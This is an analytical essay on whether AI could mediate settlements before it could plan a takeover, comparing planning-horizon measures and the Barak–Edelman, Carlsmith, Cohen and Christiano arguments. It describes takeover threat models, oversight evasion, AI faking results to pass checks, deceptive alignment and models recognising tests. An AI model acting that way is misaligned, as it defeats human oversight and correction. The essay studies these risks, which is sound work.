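# How far ahead must an AI plan to settle disputes, and how far to seize power?

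## The two tasks and four ways to measure a planning horizon

A planning horizon is how far ahead a planner works out the consequences of what it does now. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through many actions with little human help, might one day do two things that seem to require very different horizons. One is crafting a settlement, an agreement that the parties to a dispute accept and then carry out. This seems to take only a few moves, such as an offer, a reply and a better offer. The other is takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain power over humanity that humans cannot take back. Stories of takeover usually involve a long, branching plan that the AI keeps secret for most of its length. If both impressions are right, AI could become good at settling disputes well before it could seize power.

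The order matters because help with agreements is most useful if it comes before the danger. Governments or companies racing to build advanced AI could use a capable mediator to agree on limits and inspections, but only while limits can still do some good. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that agreements among humans tend to work when no side can be sure of winning a conflict. But an AI bent on its own survival might strike a bargain with humans while it was weak and would probably keep it only until it could take over. The lead is the time between AI becoming able to craft settlements and becoming able to carry out a takeover, and without it the mediator may itself be the danger.

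### What each task involves

A mediator starts by learning what each side wants and why. A government that insists on a particular border may care mostly about the wells just beyond it, and could then be satisfied in other ways. The mediator next searches for terms. Parties rarely value every issue equally, so each can give way on what matters less to it, but ten issues with four options each allow 4<sup>10</sup> possible packages, a little over a million. The mediator also has to predict how each side will respond to a package, which depends on what that side could get without a deal and what its leaders can defend at home. Someone then has to draft a text that both sides read the same way and that specifies who checks compliance and what happens if a party cheats or circumstances change. The parties then carry out the settlement.

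Accounts of takeover are much vaguer, partly on principle. Bengio and colleagues think it futile to predict the exact route a superintelligent AI would take, just as a chess player can be certain of losing to a modern program but unable to predict its moves. They offer only a rough outline, in which the AI plans carefully and acquires resources and skills, then gains influence in society, and finally disempowers humanity. They expect any such plan to be complex and have a long time horizon. That expectation is plausible, but they do not derive it from the outline, and much of the disagreement over the lead depends on whether it is true.

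A fuller inventory of the abilities involved comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report* with advice from nominees of more than thirty countries. Their subject is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They list seven relevant capabilities:

| Capability | What it means |
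|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Acting autonomously, making and executing plans, delegating, using tools, and reaching short-term and long-term goals despite obstacles |
| Deception | Producing false beliefs in others systematically |
| Theory of mind | Inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning |
| Situational awareness | Using information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is undergoing a test |
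| Oversight evasion | Getting round or disabling monitoring |
| Persuasion | Convincing people to act or to believe something |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself |

Only the first row mentions planning. Theory of mind and persuasion are as useful to a mediator as to a usurper. The list is not exhaustive, and its compilers note that experts disagree about which combination of capabilities is necessary for loss of control, and at what level. They think it would probably require an AI to work autonomously for extended periods on complex plans with many steps, using several of these capabilities in sequence. In February 2026 they judged this not yet feasible.

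### Four measures of "far ahead"

People who argue about how far ahead an AI must plan often conflate four quantities. The most familiar is calendar time, the span between now and the last event that a plan provides for. It is a poor guide to difficulty, because a plan that reaches decades ahead can have only one step, such as planting an oak for one's grandchildren.

Counting steps comes closer to what makes a task hard. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions with the environment between start and completion. Steps that depend on one another are more of a burden than steps that can run in parallel, and *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Suppose an AI must find out whether Google or the parent company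 of Instagram has more employees. It looks up Google's headcount, identifies Instagram's parent company, looks up that company's headcount, and compares the two numbers. That makes four steps, but the longest chain of dependent steps is three, because the Google lookup can run in parallel with the steps for Instagram. An early mistake in a chain can spoil every step after it, a problem called error compounding.

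An agent can carry out a long chain of steps without planning them all in advance. Otani and colleagues compared agents that planned a whole chain before acting, and replanned only if a step failed, with agents that planned one step at a time. On questions with answers in databases and documents, they found no evidence that either approach was more accurate. Planning everything at once used two to three times fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes). So on these tasks, the number of steps did not determine how many the agent had to plan ahead. Otani and colleagues limit the result to well-defined tasks in stable settings, conditions that neither diplomacy nor takeover meets.

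Lookahead depth is the number of moves and countermoves a planner examines before acting. Looking further ahead takes more computation because each move branches into several options. With *b* options at each move, a planner looking *d* moves ahead faces about *b<sup>d</sup>* lines of play. *Combinatoric Explosion*, a university course page, gives the example of chess with 30 options per move. Looking ten moves ahead (counting each player's turn as one) means examining nearly 10<sup>15</sup> positions, which would take a computer more than 18 years at a million positions a second. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts *b* at about 35 and *d* at about 80 for a whole game of chess, and at about 250 and 150 for Go. That is roughly 10<sup>123</sup> lines for chess and 10<sup>360</sup> for Go.

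Nobody plays either game by examining all of that. A player can look a few moves ahead and estimate how good the resulting position is. Programs do the same with an evaluation function, a learned or hand-made estimate that replaces further search. Silver and colleagues trained neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions in Go. Without any lookahead, the networks played about as well as the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of games before choosing a move. Adding search made them stronger, and the combined system, AlphaGo, beat the European champion by five games to none. Even a little lookahead can matter a great deal. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) describes environments in which every strategy that scores only the immediate step provably fails, while looking one step ahead avoids this failure.

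The last measure is human working time, the basis of most headlines about AI planning. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its researchers estimate how long a human expert takes to do each task, then fit a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from that time. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a figure of about sixteen hours for software tasks as of May 2026. Sixteen hours of work may contain ten dependent steps or a thousand, and it may require hardly any lookahead. METR (2026) cautions that a time horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task, because some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. A takeover attempt that must not fail would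 presumably need that sort of reliability, but a draft treaty may not, because both governments read it before they sign.

### How far an agent can plan and how far it cares

All four measures concern planning. They don't cover the goal horizon, which is how far into the future an agent cares about outcomes. An agent's planning and goal horizons can easily differ. A person may care deeply about the next century but plan only a few days ahead. A chess program may search dozens of moves ahead without having any goal beyond the end of the game.

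The philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes the goal horizon among the prerequisites for an AI to seek power as it does in takeover stories. Some prerequisites concern agency. The AI must be able to search over plans, choose between them and execute one, and its behaviour in the case at hand must actually come from such planning. It must also stay coherent enough to carry out its plans over time, and its search must include the option of going rogue. Other prerequisites concern motivation. The AI must care at least somewhat about outcomes in the world, including outcomes far enough off to leave time to gain power and use it. Finally, going rogue must look better to the AI than its best alternative. That depends on how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

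Carlsmith calls the condition about time an "adequate time horizon", which is unrelated to METR's use of "time horizon". An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might in principle benefit from extra computing power, but it may not have time to steal any. Carlsmith thinks many of the tasks people want from AI are too short to give even a highly competent agent a reason to acquire power on a large scale. Exceptions include helping a company grow over five years, and an AI might also end up with a longer goal horizon than its designers intended.

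Short goals are therefore no evidence of a short planning horizon, since an AI with short goals might be able to carry out a takeover but have no use for it. Long goals don't require long lookahead either. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a planner that adds the rewards of the next few steps to a learned estimate of the long-term value of where those steps lead. In a simulated control task, looking five steps ahead worked much better than looking one step ahead. Looking nine steps ahead brought good performance sooner than looking five ahead, but both ended up at the same level. A simulated control problem is very different from politics, but the example shows that a system can pursue a distant goal without planning the whole way there.

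### A treaty and a takeover, measured four ways

Two invented cases illustrate the differences. In the first, an AI mediates between two states that share a river. The upstream state wants to build a dam, and the downstream state fears it will have too little water in summer. A team of five human mediators would need two years, each working 1,800 hours a year, and the treaty is meant to last fifty years. In the second case, an AI seizes power in five stages: it gathers resources, hides its aims, gains influence, becomes hard to shut down, and finally makes it impossible for humans to take back its power. Each stage has forty steps, each step depends on the one before, and each would take a human expert a forty-hour week. The AI works faster than a human would and finishes in three years. Every decision in both cases has twenty options worth considering.

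| Measure | Water treaty | Takeover story | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time, start to finish of the AI's work | 2 years | 3 years | Takeover |
| Calendar time, to the last event the plan must provide for | 50 years | 3 years | Treaty |
| Longest chain of dependent steps, at one week each | 90 | 200 | Takeover |
| Lookahead depth, all stages planned at the outset | 3 moves, 8,000 lines | 10 moves, about 10<sup>13</sup> lines | Takeover |
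| Lookahead depth, takeover planned one stage at a time | 3 moves, 8,000 lines | 2 moves, 400 lines | Treaty |
| Human working time | 18,000 hours | 8,000 hours | Treaty |

The treaty takes more work than the takeover, but its chain of sequential steps is shorter because five people can work in parallel. It requires three moves of lookahead: a proposal, the replies and a revised proposal. The takeover requires ten, with one move by the AI and one human response at each stage. An AI that planned only the current stage, and relied on its judgement of whether the result left it well placed, would look only two moves ahead. A mediator could do the same, and both tasks would then require two moves of lookahead.

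Different invented details would give different rankings. For example, if thousands of copies of the AI worked on the takeover at once, the takeover's total working time would be far longer than the treaty's. Some of the entries are also less reliable than they look. METR's method starts from people who have done the task, but no one has ever taken over the world, so the 8,000 hours are purely a stipulation. Planning one stage at a time depends on a good evaluation function. Silver and colleagues trained theirs on 30 million positions, each from a separate game. An AI could learn from many past negotiations, but there is no comparable set of AI takeovers.

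People disagree about the lead mostly because they think different rows of that table are decisive. Some think takeover needs a far longer planning horizon than bargaining, so capable AI mediators should arrive well before AI systems that could seize power. Others think both tasks rely on the same planning skill, so whatever makes an AI a better mediator also brings it closer to being able to take over. Still others think takeover needs no long plan, so a short planning horizon offers little protection and AI systems that could seize power could even come first.

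## The view that takeover needs a far longer horizon than bargaining

The case for expecting capable AI mediators well before AI systems that could seize power has five premises:

1. A takeover takes many more dependent steps than a settlement.
2. Any of those steps can fail, and errors compound along the chain.
3. A takeover plan works only while humans are unaware of it, so each step also carries a detection risk, the chance that it reveals the plan.
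4. A settlement is largely free of these burdens. It takes a few rounds of offers, the parties can reject a bad draft and ask for another, and the mediator has nothing to hide.
5. AI systems master short chains of steps before long ones.

If all five hold, AI will be able to craft settlements before it can carry out a takeover.

The second and third premises have a simple mathematical form. Suppose a takeover has *n* steps, each of which succeeds with probability *p* and stays hidden with probability *q*. If the steps are independent, the whole plan works with probability (*pq*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. A mediator needs fewer steps, and *q* drops out because the parties know what it is doing. It can also recover from failure, since a rejected draft may set it back only a few days.

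The conclusion doesn't follow without the fifth premise, which is easy to overlook. The premise is well supported within one kind of task, and METR's time horizons rely on AI success rates falling as tasks get longer. But it often fails across different kinds of task. For example, chess programs could search many moves ahead decades before any program could hold a sensible conversation. So the argument needs a general reason why AI would be worse at long real-world plans than at short ones.

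### Short-term and long-term AI

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman offer several such reasons in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). Barak is a computer scientist at Harvard who now also works on alignment at OpenAI. He and Edelman expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of science, but they doubt it will gain a comparable advantage in long-term strategy.

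In their sense, a goal is short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits, as with designing a bridge, winning a game of chess or choosing stocks to hold for a week. A long-term goal requires planning over long periods and with many people involved, on about the scale of taking over the world. Maximising a country's GDP over a generation would qualify, and nobody can confidently assess a strategy for that until someone has carried it out. The distinction therefore combines the planning horizon with the goal horizon.

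Barak and Edelman argue that AI systems could take control from humanity only if two hypotheses are true. The first, which they accept for the sake of argument, is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. The second is that in several key domains, *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. They think a takeover requires the second hypothesis because the AI would have to defeat future humans who have powerful short-term AI. If short-term systems are just as good at finding security flaws, designing equipment and spotting misinformation, a long-term AI has no decisive advantage.

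To test the second hypothesis, Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. The human can ask an AI adviser to explain a proposal in terms of something measurable, such as selling at a loss now to win market share. An AI chief executive would add something only if it could find strategies that can't be explained this way. These would resemble a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games.

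This view is a claim about an AI's advantage over its opponents. Its proponents say explicitly that it may be possible to build an AI that can make and carry out long-term plans. But whether an AI can take over also depends on its opponents, so if the proponents are right, the lead could be very long even if AI becomes good at planning.

### Chaos and the value of skill

Their main reason is that the real world is chaotic, in the loose sense that small differences now lead to large and unpredictable differences later. For example, if any error in measuring today's weather doubles every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about twenty days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand.

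Barak and Edelman expect that wherever many people interact, a sophisticated forecaster will beat a simple rule by a wide margin at short range. Both will get worse as the range grows, until the forecaster does no better than the rule. Heavy computation helps most with weather forecasts days to weeks ahead, and they think macroeconomic forecasting is similar. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to focus on questions too hard for a rule of thumb but not so hard that even elaborate statistical models do no better than guessing. If Barak and Edelman are right, an AI far more intelligent than any human might predict events a month ahead much better than people do, but events a decade ahead hardly any better.

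Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this misapplies chaos theory. In many chaotic systems, information about the starting point eventually disappears, leaving only a fixed distribution of possible states. But that result applies to bounded systems. Resources and technology are nowhere near their physical limits, and both have followed growth trends for a long time. Kosoy thinks this leaves AI ample room to plan further ahead than humans can.

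Barak answered by splitting the future into a predictable component, which includes trends such as growth, and a chaotic one, which amounts to noise over the long run. A fairly simple rule captures the predictable component about as well as anything could, and complicated rules are more sensitive to noise, so simple rules should work better at long range. Kosoy found this argument suspect without a more rigorous statement, and pointed out that the world contains processes on many timescales. A planner can start from the slow ones and work back to what it should do in the fast ones.

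Barak has the stronger argument about forecasting, because a trend that anyone can extrapolate gives no special advantage to a brilliant planner. But a planner can also act on the world and correct its course. A thermostat can keep a room at twenty degrees next month without predicting the weather, because it responds to each change as it comes. Chaos is therefore a strong objection to a long plan fixed in advance, but a much weaker one to an AI that gathers resources and replans as events unfold. The chaos argument can't establish whether takeover requires a long plan fixed in advance.

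A reader of the essay also objected that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that gives it a large advantage, so an argument about what usually happens can't rule out takeover. Barak and Edelman do not claim to have proved their view, but they think the evidence favours it.

### The test scores of Swedish leaders

They reason that if intelligence were the key to long-term strategy, the leaders of companies and countries should be extraordinarily intelligent. They look at data from Swedish army entrance exams, which the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues had matched to men's later occupations.

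| Occupation | Average cognitive score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 |

If leadership required fast processing of information, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. The leaders in the table score far lower, and lower than doctors, whose decisions have a shorter horizon. Given how much companies pay chief executives, Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies would do better with cleverer ones but fail to hire them.

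These averages are weak evidence of low returns to cognitive ability, because firms and voters also select leaders for other traits. Suppose that success as a chief executive depends equally on ten unrelated traits, including cognitive ability, charisma and stamina, and that the best 1% of people by total score get the jobs. They would average only about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, almost exactly the figure for heads of large Swedish firms. Cognitive ability would still matter, because someone ten standard deviations above the mean in it and average in everything else would outscore more than 99.9% of people. An AI might have that profile even though no human does. The example assumes that returns to ability stay constant far beyond the human range. Barak and Edelman dispute that assumption, and the Swedish averages can't show whether they are right.

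The table also contains weak evidence in the other direction. Heads of large firms score higher than heads of small ones, although running a large firm involves more people and presumably longer plans.

Kosoy made a related objection, that IQ may stop being a useful measure among very able people, whose strengths lie in different areas. Barak replied that good leadership depends partly on the match between person and situation. Steve Jobs, for example, made Apple the largest company in the world but failed at NeXT. Kosoy answered that luck and circumstance affect every field, including mathematics, and that a large enough gap in talent can still produce very lopsided results.

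### Planning with an inaccurate model

A result in planning theory supports the suspicion of long plans more directly. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied an agent that estimates from limited data how its world works, then plans as if the estimate were correct. Its world is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an action in a given state earns a reward and leads to other states with fixed probabilities. The agent multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Its planning horizon is therefore roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is about a hundred steps when γ is 0.99 and two when γ is 0.5.

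The agent can plan with a smaller γ than the one that determines its score. If its model of the world is accurate, this only saves computation. If the model is inaccurate, the shorter horizon can also improve the score, for the same reason that a smooth curve often predicts better than one drawn through every data point. At γ = 0 the agent takes the largest immediate reward, so its beliefs about where actions lead don't affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies (rules for what to do in each state) could be the best one under some set of beliefs, so errors in the data are more likely to make a bad policy look good.

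Jiang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the resulting loss. When the agent knows the rewards but has to estimate where its actions lead, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ *R*(γ<sub>true</sub> − γ) / [(1 − γ<sub>true</sub>)(1 − γ)] + [2*R* / (1 − γ)<sup>2</sup>] × √[log(2*SAN*/δ) / 2*n*]

Here *R* is the largest possible reward, *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, *N* is the number of policies that could be best at the chosen γ, and *n* is how many times the agent has observed each action in each state. The first term covers the loss from short-sightedness and falls to zero as γ approaches its true value. The second covers the loss from a faulty model, and it rises with γ and falls as data accumulates. Some intermediate horizon therefore usually gives the lowest limit.

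Experiments agreed with the theory. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions each, and scored the agent with a γ of 0.99, which is a horizon of about a hundred steps. After the agent had seen between 5 and 50 short samples of experience, the best γ for planning averaged no more than 0.65, which is a horizon of about three steps.

This fits rather well with the view that bargaining comes first. An AI might model the next few moves of a negotiation accurately because it has many past ones to learn from, but with no past takeovers to learn from, its plan for one could consist largely of mistakes. However, the best horizon lengthened as the agent got more data. In another test, the planner had a correct model of a simulated exploration task but could try out only a limited number of possible futures. Its best depth increased as that number rose from 5,000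 to 100,000. An AI can therefore plan usefully further ahead as its model of the world improves and as computers get faster.

The result is also less comforting than it may seem, because the agent with the short horizon did better on the long-run objective. A poor model of the world is therefore a reason for an AI to plan in short stretches, but not to give up a distant goal. Even with an accurate model, an AI may lose little by planning only a short way ahead. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies features of rewards and of the way states change that limit this loss. It is unclear whether a contest between AI and humans would have those features. People also adapt to an opponent, whereas the probabilities in these models stay fixed.

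### What has changed since 2022

Barak and Edelman also expected AI training to favour short tasks. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries out actions and the training process strengthens those that lead to reward. If the reward comes only at the end and any step may lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If each action has a one-in-ten chance of ending the attempt, a ten-step attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and a hundred-step attempt about once in 38,000. The game-playing program AlphaZero coped because chess and Go allow few moves at each turn, and because a program can return to any position and try a different move, which is impossible when running a company or a country.

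They concluded that some powerful AI systems would be trained on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word of a text. Such a system would reliably develop a long-term goal only if that goal was somehow connected to the short-term objective. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed how much protection this offers.

Some of these premises are now out of date. In 2022 it was fair to say that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. But Stanford's *Guest Lecture* notes on a talk by the AI researcher Noam Brown describe planning, search and reasoning trained by reinforcement learning as increasingly central to leading language models' performance. Reinforcement learning used to be a finishing touch after other training, but RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* suggests that its share of computing power may now make it more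 than that for agents. Developers also no longer train models only on short tasks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (August 2026) describes models learning in long-running environments on increasingly long-horizon tasks.

Barak's assessment of AI planning has changed as well. In 2022 the essay left open whether AI could devise successful strategies that take years to enact. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, points to an OpenAI model that refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. A summary of the model's reasoning filled 125 pages, and Barak says it can clearly "conceive and execute long-term plans". The proof shows that AI can sustain very long chains of reasoning, which weakens the case that errors will keep it to short ones. But by the 2022 definition a proof is a short-term product, because mathematicians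 can check it on its own merits, and mathematics isn't chaotic. The proof therefore has little bearing on whether skill helps predict politics ten years out, and Barak still considers the future beyond a few years extremely uncertain.

The shortage of learning signal has eased but not disappeared. *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026) lists learning signals and realistic environments among the requirements for training on long tasks. According to the Stanford notes, the only definitive test of an AI's behaviour over a long period may be to run it for that long. An AI can practise a coding project thousands of times, but not a takeover of the real world or a fifty-year treaty.

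Barak now puts more weight on what AI systems aim for. He argues that when current models misbehave, the failure usually relates to the task, as when a model follows the letter of an instruction but ignores its purpose. In his view, they don't covertly pursue long-term goals of their own, so people can use one copy of a model to monitor another without the two colluding. He would reconsider if models behaved in ways that could only be explained by persistent goals that stayed the same whether a model was acting or monitoring. If he is right, part of the present protection against takeover comes from models having only short-term goals, and that protection could disappear even if their planning didn't improve.

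### Does the argument extend to bargaining?

Barak and Edelman don't discuss treaties or mediation, so any conclusion about bargaining is an inference from their argument. It is natural to infer that bargaining needs a shorter horizon than takeover, because they count law among the occupations with shorter horizons and much of a mediator's work resembles a lawyer's. The parties can read a draft agreement, compare it with what they want and reject it before it does any harm.

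Parts of the essay fit the inference badly. Settling a dispute meets Barak and Edelman's description of long-term work, because nobody can be sure a settlement will last until the parties have lived with it. The two also doubt that intelligence helps much with social manipulation, and give the example of trying to talk a dog out of a bone. If intelligence helped little with persuasion generally, AI mediators would be held back too. But the example is not very convincing, because a person can often get the bone by offering the dog something it likes better, a bargain that another dog would be unlikely to think of.

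Carlsmith suggests how an AI with short-term goals could help with a long-term problem. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically. An AI proposes one step at a time and cares only about whether the person approves of that step. If the person can recognise good steps but can't invent them, the AI's best way to win approval is to propose steps that lead to the billion. Carlsmith's list of safety-related work, much of which he thinks AI could do without long-term goals, includes coordination among humans. Governments could use an AI mediator in the same way, by judging each draft it proposes.

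The method depends on judges who can tell good steps from steps that merely look good. If an AI can win approval for the latter, its users get plans that look good but fail. Carlsmith also worries that people could easily turn a capable short-term system into a dangerous long-term one, and that developers will have strong incentives to train for long-term goals because companies want future profits as well as immediate ones.

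### Regulating long-term planners

Some researchers want to stop developers from acting on those incentives. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. They argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive humans and resist their control. For example, if an advanced reinforcement learning agent's objective is to maximise its reward, and humans may at some point withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove humans from the process if it gets the chance.

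They do not think testing can replace the ban. Michael Cohen, the lead author, told the Center for AI Policy in an interview that testers might trick an AI into believing it could escape, and watch what it does. That could work for years, until an AI recognised the test and behaved well to pass it. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers knew how to show that such an agent was safe. He also thinks a safer design is possible, in which an AI works inside a sealed room and cares only about reward it receives before the door opens. It might understand its effects on the outside world, but it would have no reason to care about them.

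The proposal supports the premise that takeover is a danger from long-term planners in particular. Bengio, who co-wrote it, and colleagues also list long-term planning, along with deception and persuasion, among the dangerous capabilities that AI is rapidly developing. But neither work implies that long-term planning will arrive late, so neither shows that mediators will come first. *Position* (2025) instead proposes regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, which is closer to counting an agent's steps than to examining its goals.

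Cohen and colleagues define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. An AI mediator designed to choose the terms most likely to keep the peace for fifty years would fit that definition. One designed only to get both governments to approve today's draft would not, but it might learn to write treaties that governments are happy to sign but cannot keep.

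## The view that one planning skill serves both

Cohen and colleagues' definition of a long-term planning agent covers both an ambitious mediator and an AI that seeks to seize power. Some people think it covers both because long-range planning is one general skill, which an AI acquires by training on long tasks of any kind. If so, an AI able to steer a hard negotiation would already have most of the planning ability needed for a takeover, and would need little time to develop the rest.

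Settling a dispute and seizing power both require an AI to predict people's reactions, keep hold of its aim through interruptions and change its plan after surprises. In the river dispute, the mediator has to predict how the upstream government will respond to a limit on the size of the dam, and how the downstream government will respond to that. If an election brings in a new government halfway through, the mediator has to find terms that suit it without giving up the minimum summer flow that the treaty is meant to protect.

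### Why developers train AI for long tasks

Carlsmith gives a reason to expect developers to build this skill even if they have no interest in diplomacy. Customers want assistants that can plan a daughter's birthday party, carry out a new experiment, finish a week-long coding project or run a company. A good assistant must be able to compare plans, act on the one it chooses and stick to it, and a takeover would require the same abilities. Carlsmith is less sure that commercial demand will also lead to AIs with long-term goals. An AI that runs a company for a year has to care about that year's results, but it doesn't follow that it will care about the far future.

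In the discussion below the 2022 essay, Barak argued that AI would be most valuable for short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, rather than for planning a company's strategy for the next decade. But *Tev* (2026), by researchers at Adobe and the University of California, Los Angeles, describes growing interest in agents that work alone for hours or days on economically valuable tasks. It introduces 1,170 training tasks in seven fields that reward progress at each step. This avoids much of the difficulty that Barak and Edelman saw in rewards that come only at the end. A 27-billion-parameter model trained this way matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on a set of computing and mathematics tasks when each model had five attempts.

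These tasks are long, but a program can still check the results. So commercial pressure is clearly producing AI that can handle longer chains of steps, but it is less clear that this pressure is producing AI that can plan when nobody can check the result for years.

### How training on short tasks could produce long-term goals

Christiano agreed with Barak and Edelman that AI's comparative advantage would probably be in short, well-defined decisions. But he described two ways an AI could acquire long-term goals even if its developers only wanted it for short tasks.

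One argument starts with tampering. Suppose a business trains an AI to write code. The business could judge the code by reading it and asking the AI to explain its choices, or by running it and seeing what users say in the first hour. Running the code is usually a better test, especially once the AI knows more than the people judging it, so competition pushes businesses towards judging by results. But this also rewards code that only makes the results look good, for example by faking user reports.

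The business later discovers the tampering, perhaps by talking to its users directly, labels these cases as bad behaviour and trains the AI on them. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that the business will eventually discover. In the second case, it now cares about events long after its task is over. Investigating over longer periods may only lengthen the AI's goal horizon further. Selection can have the same effect. If 95% of AI systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever it helps them, while 5% have long-term goals and behave well for now, removing the tamperers leaves only the systems with long-term goals.

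Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that this would become a significant problem soon enough to matter, if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022. Another participant objected that a deceitful AI would harm a business much as a deceitful employee does, so businesses have good reason to deal with the problem. The same participant added that even a superhuman AI would find it very difficult to hide the evidence almost perfectly. Someone else replied that businesses would choose whatever made the visible problem go away, much as people overuse antibiotics.

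The objection makes it less likely that tampering would go unnoticed until it was too late. But Christiano's mechanism depends on businesses noticing tampering, because they train on the cases they discover. The outcome depends on how they respond, and he expected strong pressure to retrain the AI on the bad cases and move on.

Barak suggested dividing the work among separate AIs, with one writing code and another testing it, and judging each by a simple measure that people understand. Christiano liked the idea but wasn't sure how far it would work. He compared the people in charge to a layperson trying to settle an argument between two senior Amazon engineers who each care only about looking good that day.

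Christiano's other mechanism is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training to protect goals that its developers don't want it to have. Training adjusts an AI to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. Suppose that partway through training an AI has some long-term goal. If it does badly, training may replace that goal, and the AI that people eventually use won't pursue it. So the AI has a reason to do well, whatever its long-term goal is. Few short-term goals lead to equally good performance, the obvious one being to get a low loss. Training could therefore push the AI towards either kind of goal, and it would be hard to tell from the AI's behaviour which kind it has.

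Christiano estimated about a 25% chance that this becomes a serious problem soon enough to matter and resists simple fixes. One reply was that developers might be able to discourage long-term goals directly if an AI represents its goals separately from its planning. Another was that training may favour an AI that pursues the short-term goal directly, because an AI with a long-term goal has to work out how to get a low loss as a means to that goal. Both sides considered the matter speculative.

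Neither tampering nor deceptive alignment shows that planning is a single skill. Christiano says both could operate even if the AI were worse than humans at long-range planning. They mainly affect the protection Barak now relies on, that current models don't pursue long-term goals of their own. Tampering might also add some planning skill, since an AI trained on late discoveries gets practice at predicting what people will find out and when. Deceptive alignment adds less, because the AI only has to understand that doing well now will preserve its goal.

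A mediator could come under the same pressure. Suppose developers train it on whether governments approve its drafts, and some of the treaties fail after five years. If the developers then train it on those failures, it may learn to write lasting treaties, or only ones that fail once the developers stop checking.

When another participant asked how an AI trained on short timescales could learn long-term planning, Christiano pointed out that language models are trained to predict the next word, yet have a reasonable understanding of how the world changes over long periods. This is a good reason to doubt that long-range understanding requires long-range training. Carrying out a long plan may still require such training, and later experiments have begun to test whether it does.

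### Does practice in one field help in another?

The best evidence for a general skill comes from Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. They trained a model on 363 long office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. The model first learned from 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another AI, then practised the tasks itself with reinforcement learning. It also improved at software engineering, though none of the tasks involved it.

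| Test | What it covers | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen office tasks | The same kind of work as in training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many software tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with a simulated customer | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Choosing and using software functions | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing and extending large programs | 20.5% | 26.3% |
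| Terminal-Bench 2 | Work in a command-line environment | 44.9% | 47.7% |

Mehta and colleagues also compared the model's work before and after training. In one task it had to choose university courses at a particular level. The original model identified this rule, broke it while correcting the number of credits, and then declared the timetable correct. The trained model was better at keeping to the main goal while making small repairs, in both code and office work. It also checked its work more, running formal tests in 73.3% of 731 software tasks, up from 37.5%. A mediator also needs to keep to the main goal during small repairs, so that it doesn't lose the guarantee of water when it rewrites a clause on payments.

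The evidence comes from only one training run, and the training gave unsuccessful attempts some credit for using tools and finishing normally, so part of the improvement may just be greater effort. The gains were also much smaller outside office work than within it.

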